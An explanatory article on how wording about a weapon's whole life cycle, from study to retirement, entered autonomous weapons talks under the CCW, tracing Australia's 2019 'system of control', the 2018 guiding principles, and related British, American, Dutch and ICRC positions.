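# How Life-Cycle Control Language Entered Autonomous Weapons Diplomacy

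## The Geneva talks and the stages of a weapon's life

Life-cycle language in autonomous weapons diplomacy is wording that attaches a duty, a practice or a value to several or all stages of a weapon's life, from the first study of an idea to the weapon's retirement. Since 2018, states have repeatedly used such wording in texts on autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Most of this drafting happens in Geneva, under a treaty on conventional arms. Australia developed the idea most fully in a 2019 paper on its "system of control", a layered set of controls from design to use. Governments that disagree on whether autonomous weapons need new law use similar phrases, but the phrases do not all attach the same duty, practice or value to the life cycle.

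### The Convention and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1983. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe it as a framework treaty. Its protocols apply two general rules of the law of armed conflict, the bans on indiscriminate attacks and on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, to particular weapons. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Some of their duties apply before and after hostilities, so the Convention already covered more than the moment of attack when autonomous weapons came onto its agenda.

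That happened in 2013. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic had called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, and in 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoriums on "lethal autonomous robotics". At the suggestion of Brazil and France, the parties to the Convention agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, which ran from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), or expert group for short. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the group is "open-ended", meaning that all parties, observer states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may take part.

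In 2016 the parties asked the group to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", a mandate broad enough to suit states with very different views of the problem. They later asked it to clarify and develop a "normative and operational framework", which could mean anything from a treaty to an agreed reading of existing law. The mandate for 2024 to 2026, which the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) reproduces, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let delegations draft provisions without deciding whether they would be legally binding.

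The same mandate required the group to work and adopt its report by consensus. In practice, a text passes only if no party objects. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) counts 128 parties, any one of which can block a report or a word in it. This rule favors vague phrases, because delegations with opposed aims can accept them. A phrase may also be missing because of a single objection rather than wider doubt. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group could not agree on substantive conclusions in 2020 or 2021, and a chair's summary replaced them.

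The rule makes the chair important. The chair drafts the report after each session, as the Congressional Research Service (2025), the research arm of the US Congress, describes, and the states then adopt a final version by consensus. The main chairs have been:

- **2017–2018:** Amandeep Singh Gill (India), under whom the group agreed ten "possible" guiding principles
- **2019:** Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski (North Macedonia), under whom the list grew to eleven and lost the word "possible"
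- **2021:** Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve (Belgium)
- **2022–2023:** Flávio Soares Damico (Brazil)
- **2024–2026:** Robert in den Bosch (Netherlands), who introduced the "rolling text", a draft that he revised repeatedly as the group read through it

### What counts as an autonomous weapon, and which rules govern its use

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, has a section on loitering weapons, alongside others on air defence systems and robotic sentries. The best-known example is Israel's Harpy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, and some analysts count it as an autonomous weapon. A simpler, hypothetical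 loitering munition might have a camera and software that recognises military vehicles. A soldier would launch it over a stretch of road, where it would circle for up to an hour and dive on the first vehicle that the software matched to its target class.

No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted, but the expert group's report of September 2026 contains a working characterisation. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it covers weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human being operating the system. The imagined munition falls within this characterisation even though its users have chosen the road and the class of target. On the last day of the talks, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that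 a system is still covered if people specify a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to engage. He contrasted this with an attack on a particular formation that the planners have picked out themselves.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every attack with an autonomous weapon, and diplomats keep returning to three of its rules. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, so they may target an armoured carrier but not the school bus behind it. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack on an army lorry that would be lawful on an empty road might be unlawful outside a crowded clinic. *Precautions* require those who plan and decide on attacks to do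 what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Software that sorts vehicles by shape is relevant to distinction, but it does not measure what is needed to judge proportionality. A human has to make that judgement beforehand, by limiting where and for how long the munition flies, or keep the means to intervene. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), IHL imposes its obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

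An older rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, already requires legal reviews of new weapons from the earliest stages. The protocol is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its parties must determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair remarked that study, development, acquisition and adoption "are all stages of that life cycle", so a paragraph that mentioned both the life cycle and these four stages was repetitive. He kept the repetition to preserve the established legal wording.

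The duty to review weapons has gaps. States run their own reviews at their own discretion, and Austria pointed out in 2019 that such reviews therefore do not help develop international standards. At the same meetings, a panel of scientists warned that reviewers might struggle to examine components such as machine-learning functions. The scope of a review can also be hard to define. Sari observes that a definition based on capability may include sensors and data-processing systems that are not weapons but could contribute to a targeting cycle, and that a state might then have to review those too.

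Several states are not parties to the protocol, including the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye, which has reminded the group of its own position. But according to another United Nations transcript, one delegation told the group that some non-parties had developed effective review procedures while some parties had none.

### One munition, from study to retirement

During the *study* stage, planners and scientists in a defence ministry ask what the vehicle-hunting munition would add to existing weapons, and they specify which vehicles it should attack, its range, and how long it should stay in the air. In *design*, the manufacturer's engineers choose the camera, set how close a match the software needs before the munition dives, and decide whether an operator can call it off by radio. In *development*, a data team collects and labels pictures of vehicles. If the pictures show military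 lorries only on a desert firing range and civilian ones only on motorways, the software may learn to distinguish sand from asphalt instead of military lorries from civilian ones. In *testing*, engineers can catch this mistake. They choose the test conditions, such as rain, smoke, or a tractor among the tanks, and officials decide what error rate they will accept.

At *acquisition*, procurement officials and lawyers become involved. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, carried a notice for a March 2026 SIPRI briefing that described procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machine will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that the system performs as it should (assurance). The lawyers might approve the munition only for use in open country. At *deployment*, senior commanders decide which units receive it, staff officers write the instructions, and instructors train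 the operators.

The next stage is *use*. A commander chooses the road, the hour and the class of vehicle, considering who else is likely to be driving there. An operator launches the weapon, and its software selects the vehicle. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns these few minutes, but by then engineers, testers, buyers and lawyers have already determined much of what can happen in them.

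The weapon's life cycle continues after the strike. If the manufacturer retrains the software to recognise newer vehicles, that is a *modification*, and someone has to decide whether the result is still the weapon the lawyers approved. The December 2025 rolling text recommends a fresh review for changes with a "significant impact" on how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, but it does not specify who judges significance. In a *review after use*, commanders and investigators establish what the munition hit and why, and their findings may lead the engineers to re-examine the data. *Retirement* is again the ministry's decision. It can destroy the remaining stock or sell it to users who had no part in any of the earlier choices.

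Diplomatic texts seldom list all these stages, and they differ in what they leave out. Article 36 covers study, development, acquisition and adoption. The 2019 guiding principle on risk assessment covers design, development, testing and deployment. Neither list includes use. A clause in the December 2025 rolling text covers design, development and use, but omits testing. The term "life cycle" is convenient partly because drafters who use it don't have to choose which stages to list.

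### Kinds of document, and the weight of a verb

How much a sentence about the life cycle commits anyone to depends first on the kind of document it stands in.

| Document | Who is behind it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| National working paper | One state | Records that state's view or practice; binds no other state |
| Joint proposal | Several states | Shows shared support for some wording; has no legal force |
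| Chair's text | The expert group's chair | Binds no state, and carries the group's authority only if the group adopts it |
| Consensus report | The whole group | Has political weight, since no party blocked it; creates no treaty duties |
| Political declaration | The states that endorse it | A public promise without legal force |
| Treaty or protocol | The states that consent to it | Binds those states in law |

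The labels on the documents can mislead. The group's 2026 "working papers" include submissions from Egypt, Türkiye and the International Committee of the Red Cross, but also the chair's own summary of the March session. The status of the rolling text is also uncertain. It opens with the statement that the group "provisionally found consensus" on its wording, on the understanding that nothing is agreed until everything is, so a clause could stay in it for two years and still be removed in the last week.

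The force of a provision also depends on its verb. If a treaty provides that states *must* review the retrained recognition software, a party that skips the review breaks the law. If the wording is *should*, the state has ignored a recommendation and may have to explain itself to critics. If the wording is *can*, skipping the review breaches nothing. The expert group used the weakest of the three verbs in its 2019 report, which recorded that human responsibility "can be exercised in various ways across the life-cycle" of these weapons. Because that sentence describes a possibility, a government could accept it without changing any of its procedures.

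The wording on legal reviews shows why the choice of verb matters. In December 2025 the rolling text used "should" for legal reviews, testing and training. Parties to Additional Protocol I are already obliged to review any new weapon, so the drafters added the words "in addition to their legal obligations". In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots asked in *Box IV* (2026) for those words to be deleted, because it wanted the whole text to become a binding instrument. By the last day of the talks in September, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must". Türkiye then stated for the record that it understood every "must" in the text to reflect existing obligations, and to apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own. On that reading, "must" adds no new duties. Two months later, when the parties were deciding what the group should do next, they again disagreed over a verb. Løvold (2026),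 in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept "negotiate" and that the conference settled for "elaborate".

Even with a binding "must", the life-cycle phrase would be unclear until states specified what has to apply at every stage. If it is responsibility, somebody remains answerable for the munition throughout, though nobody necessarily does anything differently. Compliance with the law would require engineers to design with distinction and proportionality in mind, and testing would require trials and records. People could provide human involvement by doing quite different things at different stages. Control is the most contentious candidate. If the engineer's matching threshold and the lawyer's restriction to open country count as human control over the strike, a government can argue that the operator needs less control once the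 munition is in the air. Critics can answer that people in the factory cannot know what will be on the road that afternoon, however careful they are.

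## Control through a weapon's whole life: the Australian paper and its forerunners

In March 2019 Australia told the expert group that people can control a strike through work they do long before it. Its working paper, "Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems", appears as CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.2 in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Its central claim, which can be called *through-life control*, is that human control of a weapon is the combined effect of the controls people apply at every stage of its life, of which the moment of attack is only one. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), a summary of the session's first morning, quotes Australia's description of a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls "at all stages of their design, development, training and usage". Australia expected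 this system to secure accountability and responsibility.

### What the system contains

The fullest account of the paper comes from Sanders (2024), a former legal officer in the Australian Army, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. Sanders counts nine stages, which begin with a government's strategic priorities and may last decades. Testing and legal review come before the weapon enters service. Commanders then govern its deployment through rules of engagement, which are orders on when troops may use force, and targeting directives, which limit what they may attack. After-action evaluation feeds back into every stage.

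In a critical piece from the week of the session, *It's time to exercise human control over the CCW*, Acheson (2019) read the paper as treating design, development, training, testing, certification, assessment and deployment as controls, along with the rules and directives. The table follows the order in Sanders's account. Sanders names the responsible actor only for strategic direction, so the other actors listed are the people who ordinarily do such work. The last column illustrates each control with the vehicle-hunting munition imagined earlier, which is not Australia's own example.

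| Control | What it governs | Who acts | For the imagined munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic direction | What the military acquires, and the broad settings for its use | Government, through white papers, strategic reviews and AI strategies | Whether the army needs such a weapon at all |
| Design, development and training | What the system can do, and what its operators know about it | Engineers and instructors | The matching threshold, and a course on what the camera confuses with a lorry |
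| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Whether it performs to the required standard | Test staff | Trials in rain and smoke |
| Legal review | Whether its use would be lawful, before it enters service | Military lawyers | Approval for open country only |
| Rules of engagement and targeting directives | When, where and against what forces may use it | Commanders | One stretch of road, for one hour |
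| After-action evaluation | What the earlier stages need to change | Commanders and investigators | New training pictures after a wrong hit |

Sanders explains the idea with a much simpler weapon, a rifle. Before a soldier fires it, a government has directed the military to acquire that particular model. Others have checked that it performs as they expected and that this performance meets legal standards in its anticipated use. The soldier has learned to operate it and knows its limitations, and superiors have restricted when and how to fire. The soldier's decision to fire is the last of many. Australia's approach depends on treating the procurement office's work as part of the control over that shot, though people would not usually describe it that way.

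### From layers of control to "no new treaty"

Australia had asked for a discussion of this kind four months earlier, in its November 2018 statement to the Convention's parties, reproduced in the Australian Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018). It wanted the talks to pay more attention to the realities of conflict and to how modern militaries exercise human control. It added that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". If that is right, armed forces have reason to keep control of their weapons whatever a treaty requires.

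The 2019 paper supplied the description of military practice. It starts from the observation that armed forces already control force in layers, through decisions by many people, most of them far from the fighting. When a weapon selects its own target, its operator has less to decide after launch, so designers, testers and commanders must decide more beforehand.

Sanders applies this to proportionality. The military value of a strike depends on the wider battle, the time and the place, and weighing it against harm to civilians is not a mathematical calculation. Programmers or commanders could therefore prevent the weapon from striking when nobody can adequately assess those factors. They might, for example, bar the munition from any road within a set distance of a village. Sanders concludes that suitable design choices and limits on deployment could sometimes be enough for a fully autonomous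 weapon to carry out lethal strikes lawfully, with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

Even so, a government could accept Australia's account of layered control and still want a treaty that specified the layers, for instance by fixing the tests a weapon must pass or by obliging commanders to limit its area and time of operation. Australia's case against a new treaty therefore also depends on the claim that existing law and national practice set adequate standards at each stage. Sanders, who is sympathetic to the approach and calls the system a "useful scaffold", thinks much of the work of setting those standards remains and leaves it to Australia. Militaries still have to specify how well the machine must perform, how checks at different stages interact, and which legal judgements they may never delegate to software.

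Australia's reasons for opposing a ban were at first more modest, and amounted to a case for waiting. In November 2017, Australia called a "sweeping prohibition" premature but acknowledged the risks, including the spread of cheap autonomous weapons to armed groups (Australian Mission in Geneva, *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017*, 2017). A year later it again called a ban premature, saying that states had no agreed definition and no broad understanding of the technology, and that some disputed that such weapons existed or ever would.

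The argument that existing law is sufficient has no such time limit. Caldwell (2020), in *Australia Out of the Loop*, a report for the Australian branch of the campaign against "killer robots", also attributes that argument to the government. Both arguments led Australia to oppose negotiations, and Acheson lists Australia among five states that by March 2019 had objected to every proposed new instrument, including a non-binding political declaration. The working characterisation in the expert group's 2026 report weakens the argument from the lack of a definition but does not affect the argument from existing law.

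### The legal review as one layer

Australia put its 2019 paper forward alongside an earlier one, "The Australian Article 36 Review Process", according to Digital Watch's summary. Australia had submitted the earlier paper in August 2018, and UNODA lists it as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.6. Other governments were also looking beyond the moment of attack that August. The United Kingdom submitted a paper on human "touchpoints" in weapon development and targeting, and the United States and France each submitted one on human-machine interaction.

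Australia had relied on legal reviews since the expert group's first session. In 2017 it described them as particularly important for ensuring that autonomous systems comply with the law, and it predicted that machine learning would make the reviews more complex. The system of control keeps the review but adds other checks. These are needed because a reviewer works in advance and cannot know which circumstances will arise, so a lawful weapon may still be used in an unlawful attack.

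The review also depends on other stages of the weapon's life. Sanders points out that when reviewers assess a bullet, they can look at how often it hits a target at a given distance. For an autonomous weapon, they need evidence that the software correctly uses sensor data to identify the objects it may strike, and that it can abort when something else enters the area of likely harm. Test staff and developers have to supply that evidence, and officials have to decide, as a matter of policy, what level of performance counts as legal compliance.

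After the review, someone has to enforce its limits. If the lawyers approve the munition only for open country, that restriction has no effect unless it is included in the rules of engagement and the commander who chooses the route knows about it. Devitt and Copeland (2021) also link review to use, describing Australia's reviews as a way to ensure that forces operate weapons "within acceptable systems of control".

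### The single attack and "meaningful" control

Many participants in the Geneva talks meant something narrower by control. In April 2015 the British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, urged states to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 (2015) argued that such weapons do not allow "meaningful human control over every individual attack". On this view, a commander needs to control each attack in its own circumstances, so someone assessing the munition would ask what the commander knew about the road on the afternoon of the attack. Under through-life control, the assessor would also consider a desert trial held two years earlier.

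The focus on use continued after the Australian paper. In its report on the limits of autonomy, SIPRI (2020) organised human control by who exercises it, over what, when and how, and its discussion of "when" concentrates on the use of the weapon.

"Meaningful human control" also differs in kind from Australia's system of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate. The phrase expresses a standard, because "meaningful" implies that some human involvement is not enough. Australia's system identifies the stages at which people can exercise control but, according to Sanders, does not specify how much is enough at each. A government could therefore adopt Australia's stages, apply the standard of meaningful human control to them, and find that some weapons fail.

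This may explain why two informed readers interpret the paper so differently. Acheson reports that Australia dismissed the term "human control" as of little use to the expert group. She adds that most countries other than Australia and Russia seemed to agree with Japan that there was "an effective consensus" on meaningful human control. Sanders presents the same paper as a contribution to the debate on meaningful human control, and as better than approaches that look for compliance at a single point. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* treats it as an open question whether Australian policy should expressly require such control.

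A third position had emerged from a discussion in Melbourne in March 2018, a year before the paper. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), suggests that there may be value in requiring a minimum level of human involvement, separate from any requirement for control. A commander might have excellent control over the munition's effects, because engineers built it well and the road is empty, and still take no part in choosing the vehicle. Better testing would not answer a moral objection to the commander's lack of involvement.

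### Earlier versions from elsewhere

The United States spread human control over several stages in a similar way before Australia did. In November 2012, its Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, an internal order on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing, training and legal review, and senior officials must approve some systems before development and again before fielding. The department revised the directive in January 2023. The revised definition of an autonomous weapon, which *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) quotes, also covers systems that an operator supervises and can override, if they can attack without the operator's input. Since the operator may do nothing after activation, much of the human contribution has to come earlier.

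The directive shares most of its practical content with the Australian system, including the reviews, the tests and the training. The department gave its staff these duties but did not argue that together they amount to human control, a term it avoided in favour of "judgment". The directive was an order to American officials, and it did not address what other states should accept as sufficient.

A Dutch report of October 2015 came closer to Australia's later reasoning by locating human control before the weapon itself selects a target. In it, two government advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law, considered weapons that nobody can recall after launch. They argued that people could still be in the "wider loop" of such an attack, because before launch they choose the target, the weapon, the time and the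 place, and estimate the harm to civilians.

The Dutch advisers' loop was shorter than Australia's, however. It covered the planning of an attack, whereas Australia's system starts with national strategy and acquisition and returns to them after use. The advisers also presented the wider loop as a way of achieving meaningful human control, and put that phrase in their report's title. Australia used a similar idea to question whether the group needed the term. By 2019 this set Australia apart from much of Europe. *Convergence* (2019), a survey of European positions by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, found apparent agreement that human control was the central element of the debate.

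The ICRC divided control by stage at the Convention's informal meeting in April 2016. People can exercise control in a weapon's development, when they program and test it; at its activation, when a commander or operator decides to use it; and during its operation, when it selects and attacks targets. This is a life-cycle account, three years older than Australia's, but it has fewer stages and leaves out strategic direction and lessons after use. More importantly, Australia treated its layers of control as grounds for reassurance, while the ICRC asked whether control during development and activation could make up for little or no control during operation.

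None of this proves that Australia borrowed from any of these sources. Both the idea and the wording were in wide circulation by 2019. One of the guiding questions for the morning when Australia presented its paper was how people exercise involvement in the use of force with existing weapons "over different stages of their life cycle". A later text that uses the phrase may therefore have taken it from the group's own agenda. Australia broadened the idea to run from a government's first strategic choices to the evaluation of a strike, and claimed that human control consists of the whole sequence.

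The following month, in April 2019, scholars and practitioners met in Canberra to draft principles on autonomous weapons. The Canberra Working Group's *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* states that the group was international, unaffiliated with any state and independent of any official position, although the document is easy to mistake for an official sequel.

### How Australia has described its approach since 2019

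In October 2019 Peter Tesch, a deputy secretary in Australia's Department of Defence, told a Senate committee that all the country's weapons "are and will be compliant with our legal obligations". Caldwell quotes this assurance and responds that if it were true, Australia would never deploy a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon could not pass review. But Caldwell is assuming a point that Australia disputes, because if restrictions on design and deployment can make an autonomous strike lawful, a reviewer could approve the weapon with those restrictions attached.

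Australia continued to promote the legal review abroad more actively than any other part of the system. It held a meeting of experts on the review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in March 2023, and a second meeting followed. Governmental and non-governmental experts from eight states took part, including Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In August 2024 Australia submitted a working paper about the meetings (listed by UNODA as CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.9) to the expert group.

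At home, the Department of Defence described the wider system to a parliamentary inquiry into its 2022–23 annual report. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* summarises a "system of controls", now in the plural, that consists of layers of governance, policies and procedures and covers all military technologies. Defence told the inquiry that the approach allows "effective management of risks". This purpose is more administrative than the one Australia had given in Geneva, where the subject was human control over force.

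The department also told the inquiry that existing international law regulates the development, acquisition, deployment and use of autonomous weapons, and that it would not deploy a weapon it could not use lawfully. It reviews materially modified weapons as well as new ones. The subcommittee accepted that existing law, and Article 36 in particular, was adequate. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, had given similar evidence but said many rules might need to be reinterpreted. The Australian Human Rights Commission disagreed, mainly because no outside body can check the reviews. The University of Queensland's research group on law and future war found Defence's policy on military AI "confused and convoluted". The inquiry left Defence to develop the testing and evaluation frameworks that would make up much of the system.

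Abroad, Australia still insisted that new law was not required and that the Convention was the only avenue for the talks, according to *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a paper by SafeGround, the group that coordinates the Australian campaign. SafeGround also counts Australia among the states that tried to narrow a 2024 General Assembly resolution on the subject. In a working paper for the Convention's parties in November 2025, the Australian Government (2025) maintained that the treaty "is equipped to address new weapons technologies" and promised to do its utmost for a successful outcome in the expert group. The working paper did not mention the system of control.

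The layers reappeared in a domestic policy, the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which applies to research, design, development, deployment, use and decommissioning. It requires layers of policies, processes, training and procedures, including after-action evaluation, to be in place "at every stage of the technology lifecycle". The policy covers AI for office work and logistics as well as for weapons, and it does not use the 2019 name.

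It does address a weakness that Sanders had identified, that people at each stage may assume legal compliance is somebody else's job. One identifiable "Accountable Officer" answers for an AI capability at any time. When the munition passed from acquisition into service, a new officer would take over, and the department would have to document the transfer. The outgoing officer would first have to record the weapon's risks and limitations and communicate them to the successor. Officials would remain accountable for their own earlier contributions, so a person who accepted a poor set of training pictures would still be responsible for that decision after moving to another post.

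The policy is less specific about the strike. The Accountable Officer must choose an appropriate "control model", and the examples range from direct human oversight to "Machine-Machine-Teaming". The department therefore requires some control at every stage without specifying how much a human must do at the moment of attack. This is consistent with the 2019 paper, which treats the strength of the whole system as more important than any one point in it.

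Australia has said little about the paper's possible influence. It presents the 2026 policy as implementing international commitments it had accepted, including the US-led political declaration of 2023. Neither the policy nor the 2025 working paper credits Australia with shaping anyone else's text. Copeland, who has conducted legal reviews for Defence for more than 15 years, comes closest to claiming that Australia was first, but he was describing a different project, "Lawful by Design". It would bring legal considerations into development before engineers make the critical design decisions. Copeland told Australian Defence Magazine that it was the only initiative of its kind in the English-speaking world and Europe.

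## Responsibility and human involvement at every stage: the guiding principles

The expert group had already agreed on life-cycle language when Australia presented its system of control in March 2019. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists ten "possible guiding principles". Under principle (b), human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and this "should be considered across the entire life cycle of the weapons system".

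The report is dated 23 October 2018, but delegations settled the wording at the end of the August session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists four versions of the conclusions, dated from 29 August to 1 September. According to Surber (2018), in *Summary report on the 2nd Session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, the talks ran eight hours over and ended at 1:10 a.m. on Saturday 1 September. Australia's paper followed almost seven months later, so it cannot be the source of the sentence.

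The phrase was in use by April 2018. At that month's session, according to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), delegations discussed the human element in the different phases of a weapon's "lifecycle" and how much control people could apply at each. The summary does not name the speakers. Australia attended both sessions and submitted its paper on legal reviews in August, so its diplomats may have helped spread the idea. But crediting Australia with bringing life-cycle language into the group's agreed text would require evidence from before September 2018.

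### The chair's "sunrise" diagram

In April the chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, showed delegations a slide of *touchpoints*, the points at which people act on a weapon. The slide, which became known as the "sunrise" diagram, had four segments: research and development; testing, evaluation and reviews; deployment, command and control; and use and abort. A solid line marked a limit on what diplomacy might achieve. National rules could cover all four segments, but international or industry-level regulation might not.

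Some delegations wanted the diagram to begin earlier and end later. Acheson (2018) reports in *Human control for human rights* that the United Kingdom's working paper for the August session added "national policies" at one end and "battle damage assessment / lessons learned" at the other. The group's agreed conclusions then listed six touchpoints, numbered from zero (political direction before development) to five (assessment after use). Australia's system of control later covered much the same span, from strategic direction to after-action evaluation, so its breadth was not new in 2019 either.

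The 2018 conclusions describe accountability as the thread that runs through the six touchpoints. They give human control no comparable place. Gill's summary, annexed to the United Nations report, records that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept", but he issued it under his own responsibility. In the conclusions, delegations agreed only that it would be useful to keep discussing how much and how well people and machines should interact at different points in the life cycle.

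The changes between Gill's April and August summaries show how unsettled the subject was. In April, "delegations" noted that people already exert control during research and development; by August it was "some delegations". The April summary also required weapons to have "the capability of distinction and proportionality", while the August summary required that people be able to use the weapon in accordance with the law. The later wording leaves the legal judgement with people, which is consistent with another of the 2018 principles, that these technologies should not be treated as if they were human.

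Delegations also discussed an anti-tank artillery weapon that depends heavily on the early touchpoints. Soldiers choose the target area and fire. The warhead contains two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan an area 200 metres across. A munition destroys itself if it finds no target, but nobody can call off the attack once the munitions are released. People can therefore influence the choice of target only before release, through design, testing, review and the selection of the area. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive warhead.

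### The British and American papers

The subtitle of the United Kingdom's paper on touchpoints refers to human control over both development and targeting. The UK took the same approach later, in 2023, when it told the group that it builds in accountability measures from concept and initial development, through legal assessment and acceptance into service, to the decision to deploy a system under rules of engagement. In its *Letter to the UK government*, Article 36 accepts that human involvement matters throughout the life cycle but raises the concern that the UK's idea of control may focus too heavily on research and development.

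The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) also covers every segment of Gill's original diagram, but it rejects "human control" as the goal. It aims instead for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Conversely, an aircraft that takes over from its pilot to avoid hitting the ground reduces the pilot's control but still does what the pilot wants.

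The paper recommends a "holistic approach" across the touchpoints, because people can often solve a problem at a different stage from where it appears. A research laboratory might fix a fault that troops discover in use, and new rules of engagement might deal with one that engineers find during development. The American measures, most of them from the Pentagon's 2012 directive, fall under three headings: engineering, training, and the interface between people and machines. The table arranges them by touchpoint instead.

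| Touchpoint in the 2018 conclusions | What people do, as delegations described it | Related measures in the US paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Political direction | Set national policy on weapons and decide what to procure | The directive itself |
| 1. Research and development | Write and train the software; give operators a way to intervene | Senior-level review of novel uses of autonomy before formal development |
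| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Show that forces can use the weapon lawfully | Trials under realistic conditions, including enemy action; a further review before fielding |
| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | Set the mission; decide when and where to use force | Doctrine, and certification that operators have been trained |
| 4. Use and abort | Activate and monitor the weapon; override it if necessary | Use consistent with design and testing; clear procedures for switching functions off |
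| 5. Post-use assessment | Establish who is accountable, from records of what the system did | Lessons from accidents, such as Patriot missiles shooting down friendly aircraft |

One of the American requirements is that a system complete its attack within the period its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further human input, because circumstances can change after launch. The paper gives the example of negotiators agreeing a ceasefire after a commander authorises a strike but before it happens. By setting a one-hour limit for the vehicle-hunting munition imagined earlier, designers and commanders would be deciding how long the original judgement remains valid.

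Acheson (2018), in *Effectuating our intention*, objected that the American approach relies on engineers and programmers to get everything right, when many technical experts warn against assuming that they can. The US paper does not quite assume this, since it requires tests for unexpected behaviour and a way to switch functions off, but it leaves each state to decide how much testing is enough. The United States also opposed attempts to codify best practices or set new international standards, arguing that rapid technological change could soon make them obsolete. By March 2022 it was ready to co-sponsor a non-binding set of good practices.

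The two governments therefore broadly agreed on the points at which people act on a weapon but disagreed on whether to call this control. On another slide, Gill had listed the competing terms as four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns, which combine into 192 phrases, from "maintaining substantive human participation" to "preserving a minimum indispensable extent of human decision". One of the nouns was "responsibility", the one that principle (b) applies to the life cycle.

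### What principles (b), (c) and (g) require

In 2019 the group kept the ten existing principles and added one on human-machine interaction, now principle (c). Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* also identifies it as the only addition. The Convention's parties endorsed all eleven principles that November. Three of the principles refer to the stages of a weapon's life, in noticeably different terms.

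| Principle | What it attaches to the stages | Connecting words | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) | Human responsibility for decisions on use | "should be considered across" | "the entire life cycle" |
| (c) | Human-machine interaction | "may … be implemented at" | "various stages", not named |
| (g) | Risk assessments and mitigation measures | "should be part of" | Design, development, testing and deployment |

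Principle (b) has the widest scope of the guiding principles but makes the weakest demand. States "must" retain responsibility, but they only "should" consider the matter across the life cycle. The responsibility also covers decisions on the *use* of weapons, whereas an engineer who sets the munition's matching threshold is making a design decision. On a narrow reading, the engineer's ministry should ask during design who will answer for an eventual strike, and it could do so by writing down the commander's name. The wording also allows a broader reading, in which people at each stage are answerable for their own part in that strike.

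Principle (c) sets a more substantial goal, since human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the potential use of an autonomous weapon complies with international law. But this interaction *may* take place at *various* stages, so the principle does not require it at every stage or at any particular one. Under the principle's second sentence, states should consider the operational context and the weapon's characteristics when they determine how much interaction they need.

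Principle (g) is the most specific about stages, but its list ends at deployment and omits use, modification and retirement. If the manufacturer retrained the munition's software after delivery, the principle would call for a new risk assessment only if officials treated the retraining as new development. The principle does apply to emerging technologies in "any weapons systems", autonomous or not.

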